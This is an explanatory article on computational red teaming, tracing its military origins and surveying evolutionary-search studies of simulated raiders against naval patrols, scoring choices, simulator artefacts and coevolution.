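# Computational red teaming: using one agent to challenge another, expose its weaknesses and improve it

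## What computational red teaming is and where it came from

Computational red teaming uses computers to carry out or support a deliberate challenge to an agent, plan or system, in order to find its weaknesses and improve it. The challenger, which can be a person or a program, is called the red agent, and whatever it challenges is called the blue agent. Blue can be almost anything that can fail, such as a harbour patrol, an air traffic procedure, a student solving puzzles, a robot or a language model. In a typical study, a program tries thousands of attacks on a simulated blue agent and keeps the ones that do the most damage. People then work out why those attacks succeeded and what to change. The method grew out of military simulation in the early 2000s, and researchers in Australia did the most to establish its name and bring it to other fields.

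### From an enemy to a challenge

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces represented the Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, which ran military simulations for the US government, used blue for the United States and red for the Soviet Union. People on the red side played the opponent so that planners could see what each side might do and how the other might respond.

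Over time the practice turned towards criticism of one's own side. After Israeli analysts failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to dispute whatever view prevailed. The US Department of Defense created formal red teams after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers how to challenge the assumptions in a plan. Computer security already had its own version by then. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had started using independent evaluators who imitated attackers on classified systems.

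Scott Wheeler, a mathematician at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, built a definition around this shift. In *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming* (2012), Wheeler points out that red need not be an opponent and may instead stand for a neutral agency, a disease, arctic frost, radiation, a wildfire, a flood or a political climate. Although a flood has no intentions, a planner can ask which evacuation route it would cut first and use the answer to improve the plan, just as with a clever enemy. Wheeler therefore treats the challenge as the defining element of red teaming. A common definition of the time leaves the challenge out and describes red teaming as looking at a problem from an adversary's or competitor's side. The challenge also separates red teaming from adversarial reasoning, the study of decisions against a thinking opponent, although the two overlap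 a good deal.

Wheeler's replacement definition describes red teaming as "the practice of critical analysis, through means of challenge and contest of argument". Its subject is reasoning, and its purpose is to improve the way people make decisions. An independent party must conduct it, so a planner rereading their own plan doesn't qualify. Wheeler still includes authorised hacking because it supplies evidence for reasoning about a system. The definition is arguably broad enough to cover almost any serious criticism, but later researchers needed that breadth to apply red teaming where red is not an enemy, as when the target is a Sudoku player.

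### What computation adds

Wheeler was writing for a research programme that had run since 2009, with Australia's task force against improvised explosive devices as its client. In a 2011 report for the same programme, Phil Gowlett had found that the field was new and that people in it did not agree on definitions. In response, Wheeler defined computational red teaming as the science of supplying "analytic tools, in support to Red Teaming", so that the exercise gives better results. Wheeler uses "tools" very broadly, to include mathematical techniques used without a computer and software that only stores data or draws a picture.

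*Computational Red Teaming* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2011) defines the term more broadly, as "the computational side" of red teaming, whether a program carries out the whole activity or only assists a team of people. A program can therefore be the red team, whereas in Wheeler's definition people do the red teaming and computation helps them. Wheeler's follow-up report, *Future Proofing Computational Red Teaming* (2012), published a month after the original, comes close to the broader definition. It allows computation to complement a human exercise, augment it while it runs, or replace some or all of the humans.

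People already disagreed about how far computers could replace human red teams. *Modeling and simulation of Red Teaming* (Skroch, 2009), a position paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, compared red teaming to chess. It suggested that since programs have outplayed people at chess since IBM's Deep Blue, they could perhaps outdo human red teams too. The comparison is generous because the rules of chess are complete and both players see the whole board, whereas the gaps in a security plan often lie in things that nobody thought to write down. This difference affects how much of red teaming can be automated.

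The case for using computation starts with human limits. Wheeler borrows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions with limited information, mental capacity and time. A program can examine far more situations than a person could in the same period. It can reveal emergent behaviour, meaning outcomes that arise from the interaction of many simple parts and that no one put into the rules. It also records every run, so analysts can replay the ones that went badly. Ranjeet, Hingston and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of Key Installation Protection using Computerized Red Teaming*, add that human red teams are slow and expensive and tend to think conventionally.

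Wheeler goes further and calls a computer "entirely objective, within the scope of its original programming". The qualification is important, and Wheeler later concedes that the method still depends on the reasoning of whoever designs, runs and analyses the model. If the designers of a coastal simulation leave out fog, the search can't find an attack that relies on it.

To show where computation could help, Wheeler divides the work into three functions:

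- Information management covers the collection, storage and retrieval of data, the way the data are structured, and visualisation and replay.
- Conduct and execution covers the running of the exercise: agreeing with the client on what the problem is, adjudicating between red and blue, drawing knowledge out of the participants and the data, and controlling quality.
- Scrutiny and analysis holds the challenge itself. Under it come adversarial reasoning (devil's advocacy, role play, contests in which the players learn from competing with each other), the testing of assumptions, and data mining.

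This is a checklist for an organisation that plans exercises, and Wheeler says its usefulness still had to be tested. It gives little idea of how a red program finds a weakness. Wheeler lists fifty smaller functions under the three headings, and only one of them is computerised search, which the best-known experiments in the field depend on.

### The general loop

Systems that do search for weaknesses differ in their details, but they share a cycle, or at least some part of it.

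1. Analysts represent blue in a form that a program can run, such as a set of rules for guards on patrol, or they connect the program to the real system.
2. Red generates a challenge, which may be an attack, a disturbance or a task. It can begin at random or from what it knows about blue. (Later work calls red's estimate of what blue can and cannot do skill assessment, and the search for tasks to match it task probing.)
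3. The program runs the challenge against blue, usually several times, because chance affects the outcome.
4. It scores the result, for example by the damage to blue or by the share of runs in which blue failed.
5. It varies the challenge, keeps what scored well and runs the new versions, until the scores stop rising or the time is up.
6. Red reports the weakness, preferably as a pattern that a person can understand.
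7. Someone repairs blue, or a program does.
8. The cycle starts again on the repaired blue, since a repair can open a new gap.

A machine can generate, run, score and vary challenges quickly and cheaply. Reporting and repair are harder, and people did both in the early systems. The value of the exercise depends on these two steps, because a list of successful attacks shows how blue fails but doesn't show that anyone has improved it.

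### A worked example: raiders and patrol boats

The early systems use two techniques, agent-based simulation and evolutionary algorithms. An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many simple actors follow rules and the outcome arises from their interaction. An evolutionary algorithm searches by keeping a population of candidate solutions, varying them at random and retaining those with the best scores, known as fitness. In red teaming, the simulation plays out the contest and the evolutionary algorithm looks for a red plan that wins it.

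Ranjeet and colleagues, at Edith Cowan University in Perth, applied the pair to a small coastal scenario from DSO National Laboratories in Singapore. Three armed blue boats patrol a stretch of coast to protect installations on land, and between two and five unarmed red boats try to slip past them and reach land. The scenario runs in MANA, a combat simulation from New Zealand's Defence Technology Agency, which represents each boat as a short list of numbers. One number sets the boat's speed. Others, on a scale from -100 to 100, set how strongly enemies or friends attract or repel it. A blue boat on patrol has an attraction of 0 towards the enemy and a speed of 60, so it keeps circling its route. When a red boat comes within range of its sensors, the attraction rises to 100 and the speed to 80, and the blue boat chases it. The encounter is not scripted beyond that. A run ends when a red boat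 lands, when blue has destroyed all the red boats, or after 1,000 time steps.

The search keeps blue's parameter values fixed and varies red's. It starts with 20 red plans, each a string of random parameter values, and simulates each plan 20 times. It then picks pairs of parents, favouring the fitter plans, mixes their values and occasionally makes small random changes. The offspring form the next population, along with the best plan, which is kept unchanged. Over 50 generations, this takes 20 × 50 × 20 = 20,000 simulated raids. Ranjeet and colleagues repeated the whole search 20 times for each number of red boats to see whether it would settle on equally good plans each time.

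The fitness formula combines two aims, getting ashore and staying alive:

Fitness = (share of runs in which red succeeds) × N² − (mean number of red boats lost) + N

Here N is the number of red boats. If red always fails and loses every boat, the fitness is 0. If red always succeeds and loses none, it is N² + N, or 6 for two boats and 30 for five. With five boats, the search reliably reached a fitness close to 30, so red got through almost every time and almost unharmed. With two boats, repeated searches ended with scores between 5 and 6. A score of 5 could mean that red gets ashore every time but loses one boat, or that it gets ashore three times in four and loses none.

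Red's tactics changed with the number of boats. Two boats kept clear of the patrol and went round it. With three, one boat drew the patrol away while the other two passed. In larger groups, some boats acted as decoys while others slipped through the gaps between patrol routes. Ranjeet and colleagues attribute the change to the number of attackers, but some of it may come from how the fitness function was written. Losing one boat lowers fitness as much as a fall of 25 percentage points in the success rate when there are two boats, but only as much as a fall of 4 points when there are five, so the penalty for losing a decoy shrinks as the group grows.

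The decoy is the useful discovery for a blue planner because it exploits the rule that a patrol boat chases whatever it sees. The planner could let only the nearest boat give chase, then run the search again to see what red does next. Ranjeet and colleagues describe this kind of repair and retest. They also describe letting the program optimise blue against the evolved red plan instead, which has its own difficulties. They want experts to check that a promising tactic makes sense outside the simulation, which is all but essential here because each simulated boat is little more than a dozen numbers.

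The runs are repeated because fitness in these simulations is noisy. The same red plan can succeed once and fail the next time, so a single run is weak evidence of how good the plan is. Yang, Abbass and Sarker (2006) addressed this problem in *Characterizing warfare in red teaming*, which they describe as a first attempt to characterise how difficult such searches are. They wanted to know how far to trust an evolutionary search when its scores depend partly on chance, since commanders might act on the results.

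### Five levels, from fixed rules to reflection

In the boat scenario, red adapts and blue does not. Abbass and colleagues based a scale on differences of this kind. They see computational red teaming as combining computational intelligence, which supplies methods for searching and learning, with multi-agent systems, which supply the simulated actors. Studies are placed on the scale by how closely they join the two. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the levels as shown in the left and middle columns below. The right-hand column applies them to the boat scenario.

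| Level | What learns | With raiders and patrol boats |
|---|---|---|
| CRT0 | Nothing. Each agent has a generic decision model that does not evolve | The patrol follows the same routes and rules in every run |
| CRT1 | Each individual agent, through its own interactions with the environment | One raider changes its speed and course after each failed attempt |
| CRT2 | A team together, against an opposing team with a fixed strategy | The raiders develop a joint plan, decoy included, against an unchanging patrol |
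| CRT3 | Teams, while their environment evolves as well | The patrol shifts its routes as the raiders shift their tactics |
| CRT4 | Agents and teams, by reflecting on their own biases and unlearning them | The planners realise that they have only ever considered attacks from the sea, and stop assuming it |

The red-boat experiment by Ranjeet and colleagues is an example of CRT2. A recent computer security study, *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), shows the step from CRT2 to CRT3. It starts from a simulated network in which a red nation tries to disrupt a server that blue needs for its mission. The original scenario allowed only the blue teams to train, so the researchers extended it to let red train too. As a baseline, they evolved one side while the other stayed fixed. They then compared this with coevolution, in which both sides evolve against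 each other.

Wheeler wants both sides to learn because opponents adapt. Insurgents may respond to better-protected vehicles with larger charges, and to better body armour with armour-piercing rounds. An assessment that holds their behaviour constant will overrate the new equipment. A higher level is not always better, though. A fixed blue and a red that adapts to it work well for finding out how a particular plan fails before it goes into use next month.

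CRT4 is harder to verify than the lower levels, which are defined by who learns and against what and can be checked against an experiment's design. CRT4 describes a quality of the learning, and it is hard to say what observation would show that an agent had unlearned a bias rather than exchanged it for another. Sheetz and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and NASA's Johnson Space Center, come closest to a concrete version. In their adaptation, a red chatbot questions a blue team, made up of a person and a language model, about the team's model of a robot's task. The chatbot asks, for instance, whether independently verified sources exist for the ways things go wrong in that domain, and the blue team revises its model in response. Sheetz and colleagues hold that this level requires people because it calls for ethical and moral judgement.

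### Who had the idea

Accounts of the origin of computational red teaming disagree, partly because some trace the technique and others the name. Ranjeet and colleagues credit Stephen Upton and Mary McDonald, who in 2003 suggested combining evolutionary algorithms with agent-based simulation to test security procedures. In 2004, Upton, Johnson and McDonald reported a first test of what they called AutoRedTeaming, on the defence of a fixed structure, in *Breaking Blue*, a short paper from the US research organisation MITRE.

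The Australian account begins later. Wheeler credits Yang, Abbass and Sarker with the first use of the term "computational red teaming", and cites a 2010 review by Hussein Abbass and Michael Barlow for the view that their 2006 paper founded the field. On that view, a collaboration between Wheeler's organisation and the University of New South Wales first brought red teaming into the computational sciences. This conflicts with the dates and with the paper's abstract, in which Yang and colleagues write only of "red teaming" and note that defence researchers had recently been looking at evolutionary methods for it. Abbass also co-wrote both the paper and the review that calls it seminal. Yang and colleagues can fairly claim the first attempt to ask how difficult the search is, but not the idea of the search itself.

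"Automated red teaming" has a similar history. Upton and McDonald used the phrase in the title of their 2003 paper, and Upton and colleagues used it in the subtitle of *Breaking Blue*, although Wheeler associates it with a 2007 paper by Choo, Chua and Tay. That paper turned the idea into a reusable framework for military use in Singapore, which could couple different search methods with different simulations. "Auto", "assisted" and "computerised" red teaming were also used, with no settled difference in meaning.

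Computational red teaming has an older root in the work of Andrew Ilachinski, who built ISAAC and EINSTein, simulations of land combat between simple agents, at the US Center for Naval Analyses in the late 1990s. He described this line of work in a 2004 book, and Wheeler lists EINSTein among the agent-based tools available to the field. Ilachinski has a better claim than any of the later authors to have first staged battles between simple red and blue agents to see what would emerge, but Upton and McDonald were the first to propose such a search as a way to automate a red team's job.

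### Out of the barracks

The loop does not require a military setting. Abbass and colleagues drew their 2011 examples from business and engineering as well as defence, and Wheeler noted that companies were hiring red teams to question their strategies. The fullest statement is Abbass's book *Computational Red Teaming* (2014, copyright 2015), which shares its main title with the 2011 article. Its publisher presents it as the first book to generalise red teaming beyond the military and security. Its examples range from job interviews to cyber operations, and its three longer case studies cover air traffic control technologies, human behaviour, and a system that feeds recordings of people's brain activity into decisions as they are being made. Abbass treats the subject as a science of risk and of challenge, and proposes a "Shadow CRT Machine" that follows a system and tests it while it operates.

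The book extended the idea of blue beyond war games, where blue was a force with a plan and red won by defeating it, to settings such as air traffic centres and classrooms. In these settings, the purpose of a hard case is to help blue's designers or teachers learn, rather than to defeat blue. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) took the idea further from its origins. It covers more than a century of methods for getting knowledge out of experts, from observation and interviews to programs that mine records of human activity, and ends with an emerging family of methods based on red teaming and coevolution. These methods challenge a source of knowledge, and a successful challenge brings out something that the source would not otherwise have revealed.

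## Searching by simulation for ways past a fixed defence

The earliest automated systems kept blue's plan fixed and evolved only red's. *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming* (Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2010) calls this design one-sided. Because every attack meets the same defence, a planner can compare the attacks' scores directly.

A fixed plan may still involve frequent changes. In *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014), the simulated defender keeps switching the platform its software runs on, but it follows a switching policy that the researchers set at the start and do not revise as the attackers evolve.

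### A guarded building and 100,000 runs

The 2004 test by Upton and colleagues concerned the defence of a fixed structure, such as a building with guards around it. The researchers held blue's parameters constant. These represented what a defender controls, such as the number of guards, the arrangement of sensors or a security procedure. Each red candidate was one setting of the attackers' parameters.

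The search used evolutionary programming, an evolutionary algorithm that makes each new candidate by randomly altering one old candidate rather than combining two. Small tournaments then decide which candidates survive. The search kept 80 candidates and ran each one 50 times in each of 25 generations, for a total of 100,000 simulated attacks. A candidate's fitness was its average score over its 50 runs.

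Averaging reduces the effect of noise in such scores, which arises because the agents move and shoot partly at random. In MANA, the simulation behind the patrol-boat study, an agent gives each neighbouring cell a penalty based on what attracts or repels the agent, then moves to a random cell among those with penalties below a threshold. *A Metamodel for Describing the Outcomes of the Mana Cellular Automaton* notes that agents therefore do not always make perfect moves. When a target comes within range, the agent destroys it with a fixed probability.

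Suppose an attack succeeds half the time. A single run gives a score of 0 or 1, which is far from the true rate either way. The average of 50 runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so it will usually be near 50%. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 11 points. But repeating each attack leaves fewer runs for trying others. Upton and colleagues used 100,000 runs to try 2,000 attacks 50 times each, when they could have tried 100,000 different attacks once each.

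Even an average score can mislead when a search picks the best of many candidates. If 80 candidates are equally good, the top scorer is just the luckiest, and its score overstates its quality. Running the winner again on fresh random numbers gives a fairer estimate. Ranjeet and colleagues did this in the patrol-boat study, running each winning plan 50 more times. With two boats, red still reached land in 95% of runs and lost 0.38 boats on average. With five, it reached land in 98% and lost 1.24.

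Chance also affects the search itself, so the cyber defence study ran the whole evolution 100 times, each with 30 attackers over 100 generations, and pooled the results.

Upton and colleagues published the design of their test but not the attacks it produced, so their work is mainly useful for its method. They found that changing parameter settings gave too little variety. Such changes can make an attacker bolder or faster but cannot add a step to its plan. The team proposed "evolvable simulations", in which the search would also change the agents' structure. They saw the exercise as a first stage, before more detailed simulations, war games and live drills.

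### Automated Red Teaming in Singapore

The Singaporean framework that Choo, Chua and Tay described in *Automated red teaming* (2007) adds parallel computing to the search and the simulation, so that many processors can share the runs. In their test case, red was the challenger and defended an urban area against blue. According to Zeng, Decraene and colleagues in *High-dimensional Objective-based Data Farming* (2011), the search varied eight behaviour settings, including how aggressive red's squads were and how closely they kept together. Changing these settings improved red's survival by 27% without extra soldiers or better weapons, so an estimate of the threat based on a count of red's forces would have missed the difference.

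A workshop study using the same framework shows in more detail where such gains come from. In *Team 7*, Lee and Ang (2006) asked which mix of vehicles a Singaporean armoured company should take into a built-up area. (The title is the team's number at a workshop on data farming, which means running a simulation across a very large number of settings and looking for patterns in the results.) They compared a company made up mostly of tanks, one that relied on vehicles that fire at targets out of sight, and one that balanced the two. Red had 44 vehicles and gunners, some in ambush and some arriving as reinforcements.

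Lee and Ang first ran the battle with red's original behaviour. They then used a search to vary 21 red settings, aiming to raise blue's losses and lower red's.

| Blue company | Blue losses, original red | Blue losses, evolved red | Red losses, original red | Red losses, evolved red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tanks | 28.6% | 35.5% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| Balanced | 52.0% | 65.2% | 70.6% | 58.9% |
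| Mostly indirect fire | 62.9% | 86.1% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

The ranking of the three companies stayed the same, but the gap between them widened. The company that relied on indirect fire went from losing under two thirds of its vehicles to losing nearly all of them. Testing only the original red would have shown that this company was the weakest, but not how badly it could fail.

The evolved settings also suggest why red did better. Against all three companies, red's reinforcement tanks spread out, which made them harder to hit with supporting fire. Its ambush vehicles became very stealthy, with values between 92 and 97 on a scale that stopped at 99 because 100 would have made them invisible. The dispersion is informative, since a commander could have argued for keeping the tanks together. The stealth is less informative because nothing in the scoring penalised hiding, so the search was bound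 to push that setting towards its limit.

### How it compared with people

Singapore's researchers presented the framework as a complement to manual red teaming, in which people devise the attacks. Chua, Sim and colleagues (2008) compared it with the manual method in *Automated Red Teaming*. According to Ranjeet and colleagues' summary, researchers in this line of work claim that the program can find unintuitive tactics superior to those that people found.

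Two more workshop studies had similar results. Chung, Seng and colleagues (2007), in *Team 7*, studied the protection of key coastal installations, with three blue ships against five red ones. The search varied five settings, and Zeng and colleagues report that it produced tactics the researchers had not thought of when red teaming by hand. Han, Chung and colleagues (2009), in *Team 1*, continued the work with an anchorage and reached a similar conclusion.

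This is modest evidence that a program can outdo a human red team. In the coastal study, the program surprised only the researchers themselves, and a tactic new to an operations analyst may be familiar to a coastguard officer or a smuggler. A stronger test would use an independent team of experienced people, give both sides the same time, and ask outsiders to judge the attacks. Any contest inside a simulator also favours the program. A person might suggest bribing a patrol member, but the idea earns no score if the simulated crew cannot take a bribe.

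The program's ability to test more candidates is much easier to establish. Ranjeet and colleagues could evaluate a candidate, including 20 simulated raids, in less than a second on an ordinary personal computer, so a search of 1,000 candidates took about a quarter of an hour.

### The anchorage: evolving routes as well as behaviour

Decraene and colleagues, at Nanyang Technological University and DSO, addressed the limitation that Upton and colleagues had run into. Most earlier studies had evolved fewer than 20 behaviour settings, such as aggressiveness and cohesion. Real attackers also choose where to go, which these settings cannot specify, so Decraene's team let the search design routes too.

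The scenario, which Han and colleagues had introduced earlier, covers a stretch of sea 100 nautical miles by 50, with 10 commercial ships anchored in an area of 30 by 10 miles. Seven blue vessels guard them in two layers, with four small, fast boats outside and three larger, heavily armoured ships inside. Five red craft attack, three from the north and two from the south. Blue can detect red at 24 miles, while red can detect blue only at 8, and blue's weapons reach 8 miles against red's 5. One hit destroys a red craft, but a blue vessel survives its first hit. Blue vessels follow patrol routes until they detect red, then attack.

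Each red plan specified a route for every craft: a starting point, between one and five intermediate waypoints, and a final point on the far side of the anchorage, so that the craft had to try to escape after its attack. (A waypoint is a position that the craft steers for before it turns towards the next.) The plan also set three behaviours:

- Aggressiveness determined how red reacted on meeting a blue vessel, from flight to attack.
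- Cohesiveness determined whether the craft kept together.
- Determination determined how firmly each craft stuck to its route. The researchers gave it a minimum of 20 so that red could not simply do nothing.

Together these choices allow about 10²⁸ different plans. The researchers ran six independent searches. Each search tried 20,000 plans and simulated every plan 30 times, for a total of 600,000 raids per search. This covers only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so the method relies on good plans being similar enough that small changes can lead from one to the next.

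A program called CASE, the Complex Adaptive Systems Evolver, managed all this. It has three parts, which pass text files to one another. A model generator writes a version of the scenario for each red plan, a simulation engine runs it, and an evolutionary algorithm reads the results and produces new plans. Because the parts are separate, a user can replace the simulation or the search method without rebuilding the rest.

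#### Damage against losses

The patrol-boat study used a single fitness formula, which fixes in advance how much success makes up for losing a boat. Decraene and colleagues instead separately scored the number of commercial ships still afloat and the number of red craft lost, both of which red tried to keep low. These aims conflict because a raider that stays to sink another ship gives blue more time to destroy it.

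With two scores, there is usually no single best plan. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, favours plans that no other plan dominates and, among these, plans that differ from their neighbours, so that the final set covers a wide range. This set is called a Pareto front.

In the study, one plan sank 4.93 commercial ships on average and lost 1 red craft, while another sank 7.97 and lost 3.1. Neither plan was better on both measures, so the search kept both. A planner can therefore consider an opponent who wants to avoid losses as well as one who cares less about them.

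In the more cautious plan, oddly, three of the five red craft kept away from the anchorage altogether, and only the other two attacked. Red loses points for every craft that sinks and gains nothing by using all five, so the search in effect kept most of the force out of the attack. A real commander might do the same, but an analyst should recognise that the tactic follows partly from the scoring.

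#### Simple routes, and a test of why

The six searches produced 139 best plans, of which 137 used a single intermediate waypoint and two used two. Determination settled at its highest value, so the craft held to their short routes whatever they met. Decraene and colleagues call the outcome counter-intuitive, as they had expected complicated routes to win, perhaps with some craft drawing the patrols away while others swept the anchorage. They saw one reason for the outcome in a plan with two waypoints, where three of the craft usually sank before they reached the later parts of their routes.

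They suspected that the scenario didn't call for anything more elaborate, because the anchorage was small and five craft could cover it with one simple pass each. To test this, they enlarged the anchorage, doubled the number of commercial ships to 20, extended blue's patrols and increased its speed to match, and gave red only one craft. A single craft would need a longer route to reach as many ships, so they predicted at least three intermediate waypoints.

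| Intermediate waypoints | Best plans, original anchorage and five red craft | Best plans, larger anchorage and one red craft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

The routes did become longer, and Decraene and colleagues conclude that the results support their explanation. The support is only partial, because two waypoints were the most common choice and only 22 of the 46 best plans reached the predicted three. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a larger anchorage from that of a smaller red force.

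The long routes show most clearly how the search can help a planner. With one two-waypoint plan, the raider sank 9.63 ships on average but survived only 20% of the time. With a five-waypoint plan, it sank almost as many, 9.27, and survived 80% of the time. It slipped into the anchorage through gaps between the patrol routes, attacked the ships and left without fighting blue. Blue can use this plan to see roughly where its patrols leave gaps.

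### Who decides what red may vary

Somebody still has to choose which parameters the search can change. Zeng and colleagues, who include several of the CASE researchers, point out that a simple MANA scenario can have more than 1,000 parameters, from which experts typically select fewer than 10. This makes the search faster, but the experts choose the parameters they already believe are important. The search may then do little more than confirm the assumptions that automating red was meant to escape.

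Zeng and colleagues therefore let the search vary 60 settings in one version of the anchorage scenario and 80 in another, including all 27 of red's personality weightings. One of the attacks it found sank half of the 20 commercial ships without losing any red craft. The red craft were strongly attracted to the central area and had a negative weighting for their own waypoints, so they avoided their planned route. In earlier searches on this scenario, the waypoint weighting had always been strongly positive, and no such attack had appeared.

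A planner should treat this result with some care. "Attraction to the centre" describes how an agent relates to a map that the modellers drew, and no crew navigates that way. The attack becomes a military finding once someone has replayed it, worked out the course the craft followed and checked that real boats could follow it.

The same study suggests that the choice of settings to vary can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. Zeng and colleagues scored each search by the hypervolume of its Pareto front, which measures how wide a range of outcomes the final plans beat. On the 60-setting version, four different algorithms scored between 41.7 and 44.4. When NSGA-II could vary only 15 settings, with the rest at zero, it scored between 22.4 and 36.1, depending on which 15. With one selection of 30 settings, it scored 42.8, slightly above its 42.4 with all 60. These are single scores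 with no measure of spread, so the small differences mean little, but the drop with 15 settings is large.

No algorithm consistently performed best either. The one that ranked first with 60 settings ranked last with 80. Earlier, *Application of multi-objective bee colony optimization algorithm to Automated Red Teaming* (Low, Chandramohan and Choo, 2009) had found that a method modelled on foraging bees did at least as well as NSGA-II on the anchorage scenario.

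A search over 15 settings that still varied widely across the population of plans after 20 generations did better than a search over 15 that had already converged. The researchers had expected the reverse, that the important settings would be the ones on which the plans agreed early. An analyst who looked at the winning plans and credited their success to the settled values would therefore have been wrong.

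### When the search exploits the simulator

An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever raises the score. It cannot distinguish a weakness in blue's plan from a peculiarity of the model, and the two look the same in the results.

Decraene and colleagues describe an example in a footnote. In 2009, Xu, Low and Choo had studied the same anchorage, adding waypoints to red's routes by hand from one experiment to the next. Routes with three waypoints did best and looked more sophisticated than the rest. Decraene and colleagues found that the simulation had probably stopped before the red craft could reach a fourth waypoint, so the apparent optimum was likely a result of the time limit. Without that check, the result could easily have been taken as a finding about naval tactics, for instance that three legs are enough to confuse a patrol.

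For their own study, they raised the limit from 250 time steps to 2,000. If the time limit alone had held back longer routes, the best plans should now have had four or five waypoints, but nearly all had one. The shorter limit can explain why four waypoints did no better than three in the earlier study, but not why three did better than one. The scoring may explain that. Xu and colleagues counted only the damage to commercial ships, so red's score didn't suffer if a craft wandered through the anchorage until blue destroyed it. The later study also counted red's losses, which made a short pass more attractive. Because the time limit and the scoring both differed between the two studies, comparing them can't show why the best number of waypoints changed.

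Analysts can catch such an artefact by changing something that should not affect the tactic and running the search again. If a supposed insight about patrols disappears when the simulation runs for longer, it was an artefact of the shorter run.

A related problem is that the search can give red advantages with no drawbacks. The evolved patrol-boat raiders all travelled at the maximum speed of 100, while blue's boats chased them at 80. A blue boat could never catch a raider from behind, which partly explains red's success rate of 95% or more. A real smuggler has to pay for a faster boat and may have to carry less. CASE lets users link settings so that improving one worsens another, but Decraene and colleagues did not use this option in the anchorage experiments.

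### The repair that people still have to make

A one-sided search ends with a collection of successful attacks. Decraene and colleagues explain that defence analysts must then examine whether each threat is serious, correct the simulation if it is at fault, and then try to remove the weakness. They note that this last step still required slow manual work.

Lee and Ang's study shows how uncertain that work can be. From the evolved red force, they drew three recommendations for blue:

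- Use better sensors to find vehicles hidden in buildings.
- Use supporting fire and deception to make the dispersed defenders bunch together.
- Use a show of force to intimidate red and reduce its aggression.

The first two changes follow from the results. The third is doubtful, because red's most effective reinforcement tanks were already very unaggressive individually against two of the three companies, with values near -80 on a scale from -100 to 100. Intimidation might have pushed red towards the behaviour that worked best for it. Lee and Ang did not rerun the simulation with any of the three changes.

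They recommended the company with mostly tanks for the mission, with heavier armour on its other vehicles. It lost 19.8% of its vehicles against red's original behaviour, just inside the 20% limit. However, the search had attacked only the versions with medium armour, where it raised the tank company's losses by about 7 percentage points. It had not been run against the recommended version, which a rise of less than one point would have put over the limit.

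A few different attacks are also more useful to a planner than a hundred variants of one attack, because they may reveal several gaps to close instead of one. Upton, McDonald and colleagues (2017) later built a tool, described in *Invoking "ARTeMIS"*, that searches for a diverse set of robust solutions, which is closer to what a planner needs than the single highest-scoring one.

Ranjeet and colleagues tried to automate the repair. They held the evolved plan for two red boats constant and ran the same genetic algorithm on blue's settings, rewarding blue for destroying raiders and for keeping them from land. The new patrol boats kept further apart and chased at a speed of 100 instead of 80. Red's success rate fell from 95% to 32%, and its average losses rose from 0.38 to 1.46 of its two boats. The extra speed probably caused much of the improvement, since it let the patrol keep pace with the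 raiders, but in practice it would mean buying faster boats.

The search for a better blue was also less reliable than the search for a better red, with wide gaps between the best and worst results in every generation. Ranjeet and colleagues warn that blue should not assume it is now safe, because they tuned the patrol against one tactic and a different one might defeat it. They did not let red evolve again, so 32% is the success rate of an old attack against a defence designed to stop it.

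## Letting both sides adapt: war games and air traffic

Ranjeet and colleagues repaired their patrol once and did not let red search again. Coevolution goes further by letting both red and blue adapt, each scored against the other.

### How coevolution works

Coevolution uses two populations of plans instead of the single population in a one-sided search, and a plan's fitness depends on which plans from the other population it is tested against.

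1. The program creates a population of red plans and a population of blue plans, usually at random.
2. It plays each red plan against one or more blue plans and scores it by the damage it does.
3. It keeps the best red plans and varies them to make the next red generation.
4. It plays each blue plan against one or more of the new red plans, scores it by how well it holds out, and makes the next blue generation in the same way.
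5. It goes back to step 2 and continues for a set number of rounds.

Some versions evolve one side for several generations before they switch to the other. The number of runs depends heavily on the choice of opponents in steps 2 and 4. With 40 plans on each side and 20 runs per pairing, a full set of matches takes 40 × 40 × 20 = 32,000 runs. If each red plan plays only blue's current best, it takes 800, but red then learns to beat only that plan. Some researchers save time by replacing the simulator with a surrogate, a fast approximation of its results. Raj, McKendrick and colleagues caution that the outcome of the whole coevolution depends on these approximations.

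The two populations can be solutions and tests rather than enemies, as *An Artificial Coevolutionary Framework for Adversarial AI* (O'Reilly and Hemberg, 2018) describes them. A good solution passes its tests, and a good test causes solutions to make errors. In a well-known early example, the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved sorting procedures together with the lists of numbers they had to sort, and the lists evolved to be difficult.

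### How both sides can keep winning without improving

In a hypothetical war game, two small naval forces, red and blue, each choose one of three plans. Plan A keeps the boats together, B spreads them out, and C sends one boat ahead as a decoy. A beats B because a tight group can pick off scattered boats one at a time. B beats C because scattered boats can follow the decoy and still watch for the others. C beats A because the decoy draws the whole group away. The table shows red's score, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. Blue's score is the opposite.

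| | Blue uses A | Blue uses B | Blue uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red uses A | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Red uses B | -1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red uses C | 1 | -1 | 0 |

Blue starts with A, so red adopts C and wins. Blue switches to B, red to A, blue to C and red to B, and then blue returns to A. Each new plan beats the one before it, so a chart of the latest scores would show a series of wins. But each plan still averages 0 against the three possible opposing plans, so neither side has improved.

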